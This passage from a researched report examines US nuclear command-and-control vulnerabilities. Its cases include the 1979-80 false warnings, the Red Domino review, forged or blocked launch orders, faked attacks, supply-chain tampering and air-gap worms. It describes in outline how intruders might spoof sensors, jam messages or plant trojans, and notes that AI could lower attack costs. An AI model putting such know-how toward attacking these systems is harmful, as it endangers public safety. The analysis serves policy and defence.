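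To find the fault, NORAD ran its equipment in the same configuration and waited for the error to recur. At 3:38 p.m. on 6 June, the false counts returned, and SAC's crews started their engines a second time. Technicians had installed a program after the earlier alarm to catch this error, but it failed to do so. GAO lists a Threat Assessment Conference for that day as well, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written the same afternoon, records that the response stopped short of one. NORAD then switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software.

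The evidence that the chip was at fault is good but incomplete. Specialists ruled out tarnish on its pins, and the contractor concluded from its analysis that the chip was the cause. But in July Brown wrote to Carter that NORAD could not make the suspect circuit fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside that sentence.

The most useful repairs didn't depend on the diagnosis. NORAD changed the line test to a format that had no place for missile counts. It installed a display of its outgoing messages and an alarm that sounded whenever a real warning went out. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's figures with the direct sensor data before they alerted the crews.

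Engineers also added a check value to the messages, a standard way to expose a changed digit. For a made-up example, take a message that consists of a line number, 407, and a missile count, 000. The sender reads the six digits as one number, divides it by an agreed number, say 97, and attaches the remainder:

407000 = 97 × 4195 + 85

So the message travels as 407000 with the check value 85. Suppose a fault changes the count to 200 on the way. The receiver repeats the division:

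407200 = 97 × 4197 + 91

The remainder is now 91, not the attached 85, so the receiver rejects the message. Dividing by 97 catches any change to a single digit, but a thoroughly scrambled message would pass about one time in 97. The cyclic redundancy check that NORAD adopted applies the same idea to binary digits, usually with a longer check value. A common 16-bit value lets through about one scrambled message in 65,536.

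The sender has to calculate the check value before the digits reach the part that might corrupt them. If the multiplexer had calculated it after its chip had altered the count, the check value would have matched the false number. Hart and Goldwater's list of repairs therefore describes "end-to-end" checking. Such a check would have been useless in November 1979, when the simulated attack reached the screens as well-formed data. It also doesn't stop a forger, who can do the same division.

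### Safeguards or luck?

In all three cases, the fault was at a point that separate streams of information shared, not in a radar or satellite. That point was a relay station in one case, a computer that handled both tests and live warnings in another, and a device that wrote the messages for several command posts in the third. Similarly, the loose cards that cut off communication with Minuteman squadrons in 1998 and 2010 did so through a shared cable.

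Officials took the outcomes as evidence that the safeguards worked. Brown told Carter after the 1979 alarm that the system "corrects errors before they cascade in a dangerous way". Hart and Goldwater concluded that people had corrected the electronic errors and that the country had not been close to nuclear war. Huessy's *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report Debunking the Claim that False Warnings* uses the senators' report to answer critics who consider land-based missiles dangerously quick to fire. Starting a bomber's engines also did not commit it to an attack. Fryklund pointed out that even if Power had sent the aircraft off in 1961, they would have turned back unless they received a further order.

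The number of alarms that were never escalated supports this view. From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine Missile Display Conferences and another 147 about signals that might have meant a threat to North America. By the senators' count, only four incidents led to a Threat Assessment Conference, and none to a Missile Attack Conference. Two of the four were the computer failures. The other two were a radar in Oregon that mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine's missile, and a real Soviet training launch. Odom, who took the call about the Oregon alarm at four in the morning, found it "chilling", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

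In a 1980 memo that Time quoted after its release, Brown went further and assured Carter that there was "no chance" of irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer information. The record can't support so strong a claim. Even if each of the four serious alarms had carried a one-in-ten chance of escalating to the president, there would have been about a two-in-three chance that none did (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

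The main theoretical challenge comes from normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed in the 1980s. Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents sooner or later, however careful their operators are. The parts of these systems interact in ways that nobody can fully foresee, and the systems are tightly coupled, meaning that one event triggers the next too quickly for people to step in. Such accidents are "normal" in the sense that they are built into the system, though they may still be rare. Extra safety devices can make matters worse, because each one adds new interactions.

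The alarms of 1979 and 1980 illustrate that last point. NORAD ran the simulated attack that caused the 1979 alarm to make its software more reliable. It sent the filler messages that became the false warning in 1980 to make sure that a real warning would get through. The conference that was supposed to end the alarm of 3 June 1980 led to an aircraft taking off.

Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan applied Perrow's theory to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argued that the false alarms came from flaws in the command system's design, and that officials avoided that conclusion by blaming a 46-cent chip or a person with the wrong tape. The refusal to pay for a test computer supports this argument, since the people who ran the system had seen the weakness beforehand. Sagan also argued that the same alarms could have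 ended worse during a political crisis, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time.

That coincidence is plausible. On 15 March 1980, a Soviet submarine exercise in the Kuril Islands included four missile launches, and the early track of one missile was consistent with an impact in the United States. The chip produced its false counts eleven weeks later. Had both happened on the same night, the officers would have lost their best reason for disbelieving the screens, which was that the sensors had detected nothing. The erratic numbers would still have given them a reason for doubt, but they wouldn't have had that reason in a case like November 1979.

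Brown and Sagan agreed that there would be more false alarms. In a message that Vance (1979) passed to Carter, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had demanded that such errors be excluded "not 99 but all 100 per cent", and Brown never promised that. Brown's confidence rested on the people who read the screens, and in private he was less confident than "no chance" suggests. The June alarms had further weakened his trust in the computers, according to a memo that described the situation as "very serious". GAO (1985), the government's auditor, was harsher, testifying that the forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions" and that false events were still occurring.

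Relying on people also creates the opposite danger. Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead someone to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after the officers had decided that the June data were wrong, and asked whether the officers could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. Neither the senators nor Brown had an answer. Blair (2014) argues that Cold War command systems were too fragile for either side to wait out an attack before responding, so there would have been little time to resolve the confusion.

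Human judgment worked in 1979 and 1980 because the officers could check a second source that the fault hadn't affected. The 1961 failure is the hardest to reconcile with the official view. In Fryklund's account, SAC had no such source for four minutes during the Berlin crisis and remained in doubt until the lines came back.

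## Could an intruder launch a missile, block an order or fake an attack?

The known failures between 1961 and 2010 were accidents. They show how far a fault can spread inside the network, but an intruder would first have to get in, and how hard that is depends on the aim. Launching a missile would require secret codes and a way to fool or bypass several crews. Blocking an order would only require keeping the message from arriving intact and on time. Faking an attack would not require launch codes or access to a weapon, because the deceived leaders would issue a real order themselves.

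Two studies cover all three possibilities. *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age* (Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer, 2018) describes the work of a group of former officials, military leaders and specialists brought together by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington nonprofit. The group worked through four scenarios, which were a false warning during a crisis, a loss of communications, malicious code hidden in a weapon's parts, and the theft of a weapon with hackers' help. *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (Unal and Lewis, 2018), written for Chatham House, a London research institute, lists thirteen kinds of target, from the links between command centers to weather data. Both studies rely largely on past incidents and expert judgment, so they give a better idea of what an attack could do than of how likely one is.

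### Launching a missile

In *Hacking Nuclear Command and Control*, a 2009 paper for the International Commission on Nuclear Non-proliferation and Disarmament, Jason Fritz argued that terrorists who got into a command center's computers could provoke nuclear retaliation by causing one nuclear-armed state to attack another, or by making it look as if it had. This might be easier for them than building or acquiring a bomb.

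Blair, the former launch officer, wrote in the 2017 essay that Asharq Al-Awsat republished that a Minuteman missile fires when it receives a short stream of computer code, whatever the source. The missile therefore can't distinguish the president's order from an impostor's if the impostor has the right codes. Blair wrote that "we don't know" whether a foreign agent could launch another country's missiles against a third country.

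The safeguards therefore have to keep the codes away from impostors and give other people a chance to intervene. Borja says that arming, targeting and launching a missile takes many separate codes, and that the officers in a launch control center don't have all of them. The president's authorization code reportedly exists only in physical form, so a hacker couldn't copy it from a computer.

An intruder could try to fool the crews with a forged order. The forgery would have to match the codes on the sealed cards, and officers in at least two centers would have to accept it. An intruder could also try to bypass the crews and command the missiles directly, but the two-vote rule and the waiting period for a single center's command would still apply. A second center monitors the commands that each missile's primary center sends. The radio route that aircraft use, which may have opened during the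 F.E. Warren blackout, bypasses the ground crews but still requires codes.

In peacetime the Air Force keeps its missiles aimed at the open ocean, so if an intruder managed only to trigger a launch, the missile would probably land in water. Blair has called this policy "little more than public relations" because crews can switch to wartime targets very quickly. That is a fair criticism of the policy as a restraint on the United States, but an intruder would have to get both a retargeting command and a launch command accepted. Borja described several weaknesses in the missile force and concluded that none of them would by itself let an attacker retarget and launch a missile.

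Guessing the codes wouldn't work. If a code had twelve random digits, for example, a forger who tried one of the trillion possibilities every second would need about 16,000 years on average to find it. An intruder would have to steal the codes or get help from someone who handles them. Borja writes that the barriers are much lower for an attacker with help from inside the missile force, even if the insider doesn't realize they are helping. An outsider might still collect information about how the force operates, which Borja regards as the first step in a sophisticated attack.

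Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer considered a forged launch order "less credible" than their other scenarios, although they thought the risk might grow. They took theft more seriously. In their scenario, the security systems fail at a European base that stores American nuclear weapons, and weeks later at least one weapon turns out to be missing. They pointed to the attempted coup in Turkey in 2016, when Incirlik Air Base, where American nuclear weapons were stored, lost power and the authorities detained its Turkish commander. Hackers played no part in those events, and nobody stole a weapon. The case supports the claim that control over a base can weaken suddenly, but it offers little evidence on whether an intruder could cause this.

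The terrorists Fritz describes would also have to pay for the attack. *When the World's at Stake*, an article in War on the Rocks, estimates that attacking nuclear weapons with something like Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, would take state-level resources "in the billions of dollars". That would rule out terrorist groups and even very gifted hackers. But the estimate assumes that people do the work. AI systems can now do some of it, so the true cost may be much lower.

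Nobody has published evidence that an outsider ever obtained working launch codes or got a silo to accept a command. There is therefore a fairly strong public case that an unauthorized launch is unlikely, but it depends on procedures that outsiders know only in outline, and it is weakest for a launch attempted by an insider.

### The transmitter in Maine

Blair's most specific claim about forged orders concerns a radio transmitter in Maine that the Navy used to send launch orders to missile submarines in the Atlantic. In the mid-1990s, the essay says, the Pentagon discovered a firewall gap that could have let outside hackers take control of the transmitter. Blair wrote that the Navy was so alarmed that it radically changed its procedures, so that submarine crews would never accept an unexpected launch order unless they could verify it through a second source.

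Blair learned this from interviews with military officials he did not name. Unal and Lewis also describe a Navy rule for launch orders that come at an unexpected time, but in their version the submarine has to surface to validate the order. They give no source for the rule, so their account may independently confirm the change in procedure or may come from Blair's earlier accounts. Neither version cites a released document, and there is no public evidence that anyone exploited the gap.

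Even if Blair's account is accurate, controlling the transmitter would not have been enough to launch a missile. The transmitter carries coded messages, and the submarine's crew would have had to accept the intruder's message as authentic. Silencing the transmitter would have been much simpler, so the flaw Blair describes was probably more useful for blocking real orders than for sending convincing false ones.

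The reported remedy involves the same conflict between "always" and "never", because the Navy would have made a false launch less likely by making a real one slower and easier to prevent. An enemy who wanted to stop a surprise order previously had to keep every copy of it from reaching the submarine, but under the new procedure could let the order through and block the confirmation.

### Blocking an order

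Blocking an order is easier than forging one because it only requires corrupting part of the message. The authentication codes that protect against forgery can help an intruder do this, since a crew will reject a real order if it arrives too garbled to match the codes.

An example with made-up error rates shows how quickly small errors add up. Suppose that interference garbles each of the 150 or so characters in an emergency action message with a probability of 1 percent, independently of the others. The probability that the whole message arrives intact is then

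0.99¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22

so nearly four out of five copies would be spoiled. But the military sends the same order by several routes and can repeat it. If ten copies traveled independently under these conditions, the probability that at least one arrived intact would be

1 − (1 − 0.22)¹⁰ ≈ 0.92

Real systems also correct some errors automatically, which would improve the odds further. An intruder therefore has to interfere with almost every route, or find a point that the routes share. But if the president wants to launch before incoming warheads arrive, delaying the order by ten or fifteen minutes could be as effective as blocking it permanently.

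Unal and Lewis use the term jamming for both flooding a computer network with traffic and drowning out a radio signal. They consider landlines and satellites fairly robust in peacetime but think satellites may be more vulnerable in a conflict. They also note that the United States has only a few mobile systems to fall back on if an enemy attacks the fixed ones.

In Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer's scenario, Russian commanders receive an unlikely warning of incoming missiles and can't reach their American counterparts to ask about it. They also considered attacks that cut communications between leaders and the military, or between crews and weapons. To show that such attacks are feasible, they cited civilian cases. In 2015, attackers cut off electricity in Ukraine and flooded the power company's phone lines, so customers couldn't report the outage. In 2003, the Slammer worm got into the Davis-Besse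 nuclear power station in Ohio and disabled a safety display for five hours. Slammer spread so aggressively that it used up the capacity of the networks it infected.

They also wrote that a cyberattack could have caused the 2010 blackout at F.E. Warren. It probably could have, but an attacker would first have had to get into a computer on the shared cable, and the loose card isn't evidence of how difficult that would be. The civilian cases have a similar weakness. They prove that flooding works on networks outsiders can reach, but not that anyone can flood a military network with no direct connection to the internet.

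General Robert Kehler, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate in 2013 that no critical vulnerability would prevent the use of nuclear weapons in a conflict or cut the command off from the president, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Securing Command*. He was testifying after the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, had warned about cyberattacks. He added, "We don't know what we don't know." Fox News' *Official worried about cyber attacks on US nuclear command and control* quotes him as "very concerned" about a possible attack on the system, even though he thought its age made it less vulnerable. His assurance carries considerable weight because he is a named official who had access to the secret evidence, but it covers only the weaknesses that Strategic Command had found by then.

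Outsiders can't work out the odds for themselves. An order succeeds only if the message gets through and the weapon then works, so, roughly,

P(order succeeds) = P(message gets through) × P(weapon works)

If the two probabilities were 0.95 and 0.90, the order would succeed about 86 percent of the time. The military tests the communications regularly, with annual missile launches through the airborne system and simulated launches twice a year. But Hayes found that Strategic Command's rules don't combine the results for communications with those for the weapons' reliability, so the overall probability is unknown. The test data are also classified. Even a published figure might not help much, because tests in normal conditions don't measure how the network performs while someone is trying to disrupt it.

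Cortino and Murphy's 2026 primer for the Institute for Security and Technology warns that attackers have gained new ways since the Cold War to disrupt the flow of information for nuclear operations, and that more states are willing to use them. The Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026) predicts that digital equipment will make the network faster and more resilient, but also create "unprecedented vulnerabilities" in computers, satellites and radio links. Both are broad judgments about the threat, not evidence that an intruder has blocked a nuclear order.

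### What did Red Domino find?

An intruder could also let the order through but disable the missiles meant to carry it out. The main dispute about Red Domino, the review that President Obama ordered after the F.E. Warren blackout, is whether this was possible. According to VICE News, the investigators had to examine whether a rogue actor could hack into the arsenal and launch an attack. Their 88-page report, completed on 11 December 2011, is classified, so the public knows of its contents only through people who have described them.

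In a March 2017 essay, Blair cited officials involved in the investigation as saying that it had found "deficiencies". One involved internet connections at the Minuteman silos, which hackers could have used to shut down the missiles' flight guidance systems. Repairs would have taken days or weeks. Such an attack would have been much worse than the 45-minute blackout, but it would not have allowed anyone to launch a missile.

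Robert Morris, a retired Air Force colonel and cybersecurity specialist who co-wrote the report, contradicted Blair the following month. "Quite frankly, everything came back clean," Morris told VICE News. "We really didn't find anything."

An earlier and less noticed account probably refers to the same review. On 28 March 2012, Lieutenant General James Kowalski, the head of Air Force Global Strike Command, appeared before a Senate subcommittee and submitted a written statement, *Status of Air Force Nuclear and Strategic Systems* (2012). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cyber Secure* reports that Kowalski described a newly completed study, lasting about a year, of the Minuteman III's exposure to cyberattack. The study found the missile "an invulnerable system in terms of getting into the actual command and control". Kowalski said that some supporting systems might have been vulnerable and that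 the command had "already taken measures to close those gaps". The magazine doesn't use the name Red Domino, but the study's subject and timing match.

If it was the same review, Blair and Kowalski may both have been right. Kowalski's strong claim was about getting into the command and control system, while Blair's was about damaging the guidance system. If the Air Force counted a maintenance or data connection at the silos as a supporting system, Blair's deficiency might be one of Kowalski's gaps, and the Air Force had dealt with it five years before Blair wrote about it. This is an inference, and it has two problems. Morris said the team found nothing, which is hard to reconcile with gaps of any kind. VICE News also describes the missile force as having no connection to the internet, so either that description is too simple or Blair used "internet connections" loosely to mean another kind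 of link.

All three are imperfect witnesses. Morris helped write the report and spoke under his own name, but he was defending his own work and couldn't have publicly confirmed a classified flaw. Blair had decades of contacts in the nuclear forces, but he relied on unnamed officials and did not claim to have read the report. He also co-founded Global Zero, which campaigns to eliminate nuclear weapons. Kowalski was responsible for the missiles and had good reason to reassure the senators. His remark about gaps is more informative than the rest of his testimony because he had no obvious motive to invent it. A year-long study could not justify the word "invulnerable".

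The Chatham House study repeats Blair's claim about the weakness in the silos' connections and doesn't independently confirm it. Unal and Lewis write that a report issued by the Obama administration "revealed" the weakness, but that report was secret, and their footnote leads to Blair's essay. Both accounts therefore rest on the same anonymous officials.

VICE News reported in 2017 that Speaking Truth to Power, the group that obtained the documents about the blackout, had sued under the Freedom of Information Act to make the Red Domino report public. The complaint that Courthouse News described asks for records of the blackout and doesn't mention Red Domino, so the group may have filed two lawsuits, or expanded a single one. There seems to be no public account of how the Red Domino case ended.

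### Faking an attack

Codes, sealed cards and voting crews protect against launch orders from people who have no right to give them, but not against a president who orders a launch based on false information. That order would be valid, so it would pass every check and the crews would carry it out.

Blair told VICE News that this was his greatest concern. Briefings to the president have to be very fast, he said, and the data behind them could be "a mirage that somebody has created". Lieutenant General Jack Weinstein, a senior Air Force official for nuclear matters, disputed that a false alarm could lead to a launch and pointed to "many different levels of safeguards" and a "very rigid" system for executing orders. The rigid system doesn't address Blair's concern, because it would also execute an order based on false data. Preventing such a launch depends on how well the safeguards work before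 the president decides.

Software combines the warning satellites' data to calculate where an object came from and where it will land. Borja notes that ground crews have less than five minutes to decide whether to report a detection. An intruder could try to alter the sensor readings, the software's calculations, the messages between command posts or the officers' displays. Unal and Lewis distinguish manipulating data, which means changing real information, from spoofing, which means creating false information that seems to come from a legitimate source.

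An attacker can fool a sensor without breaking into a computer. In the early 1960s, according to a CIA history that Unal and Lewis cite, the United States fed false images to Soviet air defense radars in Cuba to test the equipment and its operators. That operation fooled only one kind of sensor. To fake a missile attack on the United States today, an intruder would have to produce matching evidence from infrared satellites and radars, or corrupt a point where the two data streams merge.

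Corrupting the equipment that handles the sensors' reports looks more practical, since the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 both arose there. But an intruder would also have to corrupt the separate data feeds that exposed those errors and keep the officers from learning the truth by telephone, though only until the president decided.

Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer asked whether a false warning of this kind could really happen and answered, "Absolutely." They cited the faulty chip of 1980 and a Soviet alarm in 1983, when a satellite system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for five missiles. These cases prove that warning systems can display attacks that aren't happening, but neither involved an intruder, and in both cases people rejected the false data. "Absolutely" is therefore a reasonable answer about the false display but too confident about the intrusion. Borja provides some more direct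 evidence about the satellites, citing documents released in 2016 in which testers raised concerns about the satellites' cybersecurity and reported that nobody had completed a penetration test, in which specialists try to break in.

Unal and Lewis conclude that dual phenomenology, the two-sensor check, "is not infallible" because it depends on communications that an attacker might compromise. They add that if an intruder got into some of the main parts of the warning system, officials would at the very least lose confidence in the check. Even an intruder who failed to fake a convincing attack might therefore make officials more likely to doubt warnings of a real one.

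The timing of a false warning also affects how believable it is. Suppose that r is the probability that a real attack begins on a given night and f is the probability that someone stages a perfect fake. If the screens show an attack, the probability that it is real is

P(real | warning) = r / (r + f)

Suppose that in a quiet period r is one in ten million and f is one in a million. With these invented figures, the chance that the warning is real is only 9 percent. If r rose to one in ten thousand in a severe crisis and f stayed the same, that chance would rise to 99 percent. But an intruder would presumably choose a crisis because officers would be more likely to believe the warning, so f would rise too. If f also reached one in ten thousand, the chance would be 50 percent. The screens would look the same in each case, and nobody in the conference would know f.

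A state that made a fake attack on the United States appear to come from its own territory would invite nuclear retaliation. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer therefore thought the most likely culprit was a nonstate group or a third party hoping to start a war between two others. They thought a state planning a real attack was more likely to interfere with the warning system so that it did not show the incoming missiles.

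## How could compromised parts, software or suppliers get in?

An intruder who can't reach a nuclear network from outside could try to get its owner to install something that has already been tampered with. In a *supply-chain compromise*, someone alters a part, program or service before or during delivery to its user. The item arrives with the right paperwork, and a technician with a security clearance installs it. There is no public evidence that this has happened to the American nuclear command network. But Pentagon auditors found in 2018 that the office buying new missile-warning satellites couldn't list all of the satellites' critical parts or say who had made them.

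### From design to repair

A dishonest designer working on a custom chip for a military satellite terminal could add a circuit that does nothing until it receives a particular signal, and a programmer could hide something similar in a few lines of code. Colleagues who review the design have the best chance of noticing, because they know what each piece is for. Later tests mostly check that the chip meets its specification, and a dormant circuit doesn't interfere with that. If the trigger were a 64-bit number, a tester who tried a billion numbers per second would need about 585 years to try them all.

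Parts and software can also contain accidental flaws, which an intruder can exploit just like planted ones. Borja cites a 2012 survey by the Software Engineering Institute, a Pentagon-funded research center, which found that most errors in safety-critical systems arose during design but that developers discovered them only in later testing. Some are then impossible to repair fully. Spectre, a weakness revealed in January 2018, affected almost all modern processors. The makers' patches never completely fixed it, and customers couldn't buy safer chips because every chip on the market had the flaw. Borja calls Spectre a "hardware trojan", a term for a deliberately planted circuit, but it was an unintended result of how engineers had made processors faster.

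At the factory, someone could change a chip's layout or load altered firmware, the software built into a device. Inspectors can compare a finished chip with its design, but a thorough comparison usually destroys the chip, so they examine only a sample. If 5 chips in a batch of 1,000 were altered and inspectors took 50 apart, they would have about a 23 percent chance of finding an altered one.

Factory machines contain computers too. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that builds and maintains American warheads, estimated that it could have hundreds of thousands of such systems, according to HSToday's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity*. Government auditors found that the agency had only begun to list them. NNSA officials said that current warheads contain little vulnerable computing because they are old, but that models due after 2030 may contain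 more.

A thief could swap a genuine part for a fake during delivery. Warehouse staff check labels, seals and quantities, but a competent forger would copy all three. An intruder could use shipping records to choose the right box. A Pentagon task force concluded in November 2018 that the Defense Department's inventory systems were potentially vulnerable to cyberattack, according to Business Insurance's *GAO criticizes Defense Logistics Agency's cyber risk management*.

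The technician installing the part could set it up wrongly or connect an infected laptop to it. The usual check is to switch the equipment on and see whether it works. The loose card at F.E. Warren would have passed, since it worked for ten hours.

Software updates add new code to a system for as long as it is in service. A supplier normally attaches a digital signature, which proves that someone with the supplier's secret key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the supplier knew what was in it. In 2020, intruders inserted their own code into updates for a network management program before its maker, the Texas company SolarWinds, signed them. Customers who followed the usual advice to update promptly were exposed. Up to 18,000 customers installed the updates, and the code went undiscovered for about nine months, until a security firm found it.

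Repairs become riskier as equipment ages. GAO reported that some original manufacturers for the B-52 bomber may no longer exist and that replacement parts could take years to obtain. Buyers may then turn to brokers or salvaged parts, whose history is hard to trace. A mechanic focused on getting the equipment working again may not notice that a part has been tampered with, because it can still work normally.

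### Why buy commercial parts?

Commercial parts are cheap mainly because many customers share the cost of designing them:

cost per chip = design cost / number sold + cost of making one

The Pentagon has sought to use commercial systems in future nuclear communications, according to the Congressional Research Service. Commercial chips can be much cheaper because more buyers share the design cost. If a chip costs $50 million to design and $10 to make, each one costs $500,010 when a satellite program buys 100, but $11 when phone makers buy 50 million. Commercial chips are also often faster, and their many users find faults that a small military program might miss.

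But a company that sells 50 million chips has little reason to show its designs to a customer who wants 100, or to tell that customer when it changes factories. Its own suppliers may also be hard to trace. The DoD Inspector General's *Air Force Space Command Supply Chain Risk Management of Strategic Capabilities* (2018) reproduces an official example in which a programmable chip in a radar comes from a fourth-tier supplier, four steps down the supply chain from the main contractor. If every company in such a chain bought from ten others, the main contractor would have 10,000 fourth-tier suppliers.

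The Pentagon therefore relies heavily on its contractors' word. In 2016, the House Armed Services Committee worried that contractors were passing on subcontractors' assurances supported by little or no data. The NNSA has had a similar problem. It requires contractors to oversee their subcontractors' cybersecurity, but three of the seven contractors GAO questioned did not think this was part of their contract, according to FedScoop's *Watchdog report identifies cybersecurity failings at National Nuclear Security Administration*.

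Commercial parts do have the security advantage of anonymity. A saboteur at a phone-chip factory doesn't know which chips will end up in a command post, whereas the maker of a custom military chip can guess what it is for. Pentagon policy therefore calls for extra protection when a supplier can tell that a part has a military use. Anonymity protects less against software tampering, because code is so easy to copy. The SolarWinds intruders could send their code to thousands of customers and then choose the few they wanted to spy on.

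### Crossing an air gap

In 2008, the agent.btz worm reached the Pentagon's air-gapped secret networks. The infection started with a flash drive inserted into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East, William Lynn, then deputy defense secretary, disclosed two years later. The worm copied itself onto other drives, which people carried between computers. It couldn't send stolen files directly out of an isolated network, so getting them out would have required another transfer across the air gap. The Pentagon temporarily banned removable drives and took more than a year to clean up. Nobody has published evidence that the worm interfered with nuclear command.

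The Stuxnet worm, which security researchers discovered in 2010, targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where the control computers were cut off from the internet. Researchers believe it arrived on removable drives or maintenance computers, probably through contractors who worked at the plant. It physically damaged centrifuges by changing their speed while the operators' displays showed normal readings. It carried valid digital signatures made with keys stolen from two hardware companies.

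A silo or command post could be exposed in a similar way, since its technicians also have to bring in test equipment and new software. But the two cases are weaker evidence of how much harm would follow. Agent.btz spread widely without any known effect on operations. Stuxnet's makers needed detailed knowledge of one plant's machinery, and anyone trying to sabotage a missile squadron would need similar knowledge of equipment that is rare and partly secret.

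### The satellites' missing parts list

The 2018 audit is the most detailed public account of supply-chain security in the nuclear warning system. It focused on the fifth and sixth satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) and on an upgrade to its ground equipment. The auditors found shortcomings in how the Air Force carried out four requirements of Pentagon policy: identifying every critical component, having intelligence analysts vet its supplier, buying custom chips from accredited makers and testing for malicious changes.

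The program office had listed whole assemblies without the chips inside them. When the auditors picked one assembly and asked for a breakdown, officials said they would have to request it from the contractor, perhaps at extra cost. The list also omitted all software and firmware, and officials couldn't name the developers or their nationalities. (A similar question arose in Britain over software for submarine engineers.)

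An annex to the satellite contract named 58 custom chips that were missing from the critical parts list. The contract exempted all 58 from the rule on accredited makers, and officials knew of no waiver that allowed this. The contract still asked the contractor to help assess each chip's risk with a questionnaire. The office could produce only three completed questionnaires, and none of their part numbers matched the 58 chips.

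The vetting failed for a related reason, and the analysts never replied to the Air Force. The Air Force had given them the main contractor's name and address but not those of the chip suppliers. It had also marked every component as high priority, from complex assemblies to ordinary commercial network switches.

No one had independently checked whether the contractor was following the supply-chain rules, either. A 2016 security survey covered combinations for safes and end-of-day checks but not parts. A second survey, in November 2017, included a question about whether critical components were protected. The answer was that staff received training and access to the buildings was restricted.

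Officials wanted the exemption so they could use the same suppliers and parts as on the third and fourth satellites, which would save money and avoid changing the design. This was sensible engineering, because new chips can introduce new errors. However, a part's good record in orbit doesn't rule out a hidden function that nobody has triggered.

The auditors reviewed the FAB-T satellite terminals in less depth, and censors removed most of the findings. The auditors reported concerns "similar" to those about SBIRS, but in one readable passage they wrote that the FAB-T office gave the analysts enough information to assess its suppliers, and that the analysts did so.

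The auditors concluded that an adversary "has opportunity" to tamper with the hardware and software, but they didn't report any tampering. Todd Harrison, a defense analyst quoted by Breaking Defense, pointed out that the audit had really measured whether the Air Force complied with policy. The auditors also reviewed only the Air Force's procedures, so the contractors may have been more careful than the government's files suggest. But the missing list was a serious weakness, because officials who don't know which chips they have can't tell whether a newly discovered flaw affects their systems.

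The Air Force agreed to all the recommendations and promised to finish the fixes by March 2020. The two satellites went into orbit in 2021 and 2022, and their chips cannot be replaced there.

The SBIRS audit was the second of four that Congress requested. The first, in 2017, found that the Missile Defense Agency also lacked an accurate list of critical components for its main system against long-range missiles. The third, the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of DoD Supply Chain Risk Management Program* (2020), bears most directly on nuclear command. It was meant to determine whether the Pentagon had reduced the risk of sabotage through suppliers in one or more critical systems for nuclear command and control. Its findings are secret, and only its title and date are public.

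In the fourth, the DoD Inspector General (2020) examined the Navy's Trident II missile. The published version is heavily censored, but it shows that the Pentagon's 2012 supply-chain rules set no requirements for identifying critical parts in systems already in service by then. Trident II entered service in 1990 with a planned life of 25 years, and the Navy expects to use it until about 2040. Much of the nuclear command network is also older than the rules, so the gap probably affected it too. Officials promised to clarify the policy by the end of 2020.

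In January 2026, the DoD Inspector General's *Project Announcement* (2026) opened an audit of cybersecurity in "high-risk" nuclear command systems. No results were public by early December.

### How close have intruders come?

Equipment near a nuclear base does not necessarily have access to the base's network. In May 2024, President Biden ordered MineOne, a company majority-owned by Chinese nationals, to sell a cryptocurrency mine within a mile of F.E. Warren Air Force Base and remove its equipment. The order said that some of the equipment could be used for spying. A radio receiver would be easy to hide in a building full of computers, but the government published no evidence that anyone had used the mine to spy or had connected it to the base's systems.

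According to a 2022 CNN report, the FBI found that equipment from the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei on rural cell towers near missile fields could capture and disrupt restricted military communications, including those of Strategic Command. Huawei denied that its equipment could do this. CNN's sources were anonymous, and there was no public proof that the equipment had intercepted anything. A cell tower can't tap the buried cable between Minuteman silos, so nearby radio traffic and the phones of people who work at the base seem more likely targets.

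Intruders have breached the NNSA's networks twice, including in 2020 through SolarWinds updates. Fortune (2020), citing an anonymous source, reported that the 2020 hack affected unclassified systems. The Energy Department said the breach was limited to business systems, according to Gizchina's *US nuclear agency hit in Microsoft server vulnerability hack*.

In July 2025, intruders exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's widely used program for sharing documents. Nobody had tampered with the product this time, but the flaws gave the intruders a similar opening. An Energy Department spokesman, Ben Dietderich, confirmed that the NNSA was affected and said only a small number of systems were involved, Cyber Daily reported. A source told Bloomberg Law that no sensitive or classified information was known to have been compromised (*Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack*,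 2025). Microsoft said three Chinese groups had been exploiting the flaws since as early as 7 July, according to *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says* (Salem, 2025). Microsoft released patches on 19 July, a day after the attack began affecting the department.

Hackers breached the IT systems of the Kansas City plant that makes about 80 percent of the non-nuclear parts in American nuclear weapons, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Foreign Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws to Breach US Nuclear Weapons Plant*. The hackers may have been Chinese state hackers or Russian criminals, according to a CSO report quoted in Slashdot's *Foreign Hackers Breached a US Nuclear Weapons Plant Via SharePoint Flaws*. There is no public evidence that they reached the production machinery. This is still the most worrying of the NNSA breaches, because altering a part there would compromise the weapon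 itself through its supply chain. Altering a part would not give anyone access to the network that carries launch orders.

ProPublica reported in July 2025 that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems that held sensitive but unclassified data. Americans with security clearances, known as digital escorts, entered the engineers' commands for them, but many lacked the expertise to recognize a harmful one. Microsoft soon stopped using China-based engineers for this work, and there is no public evidence that any of them abused the arrangement.

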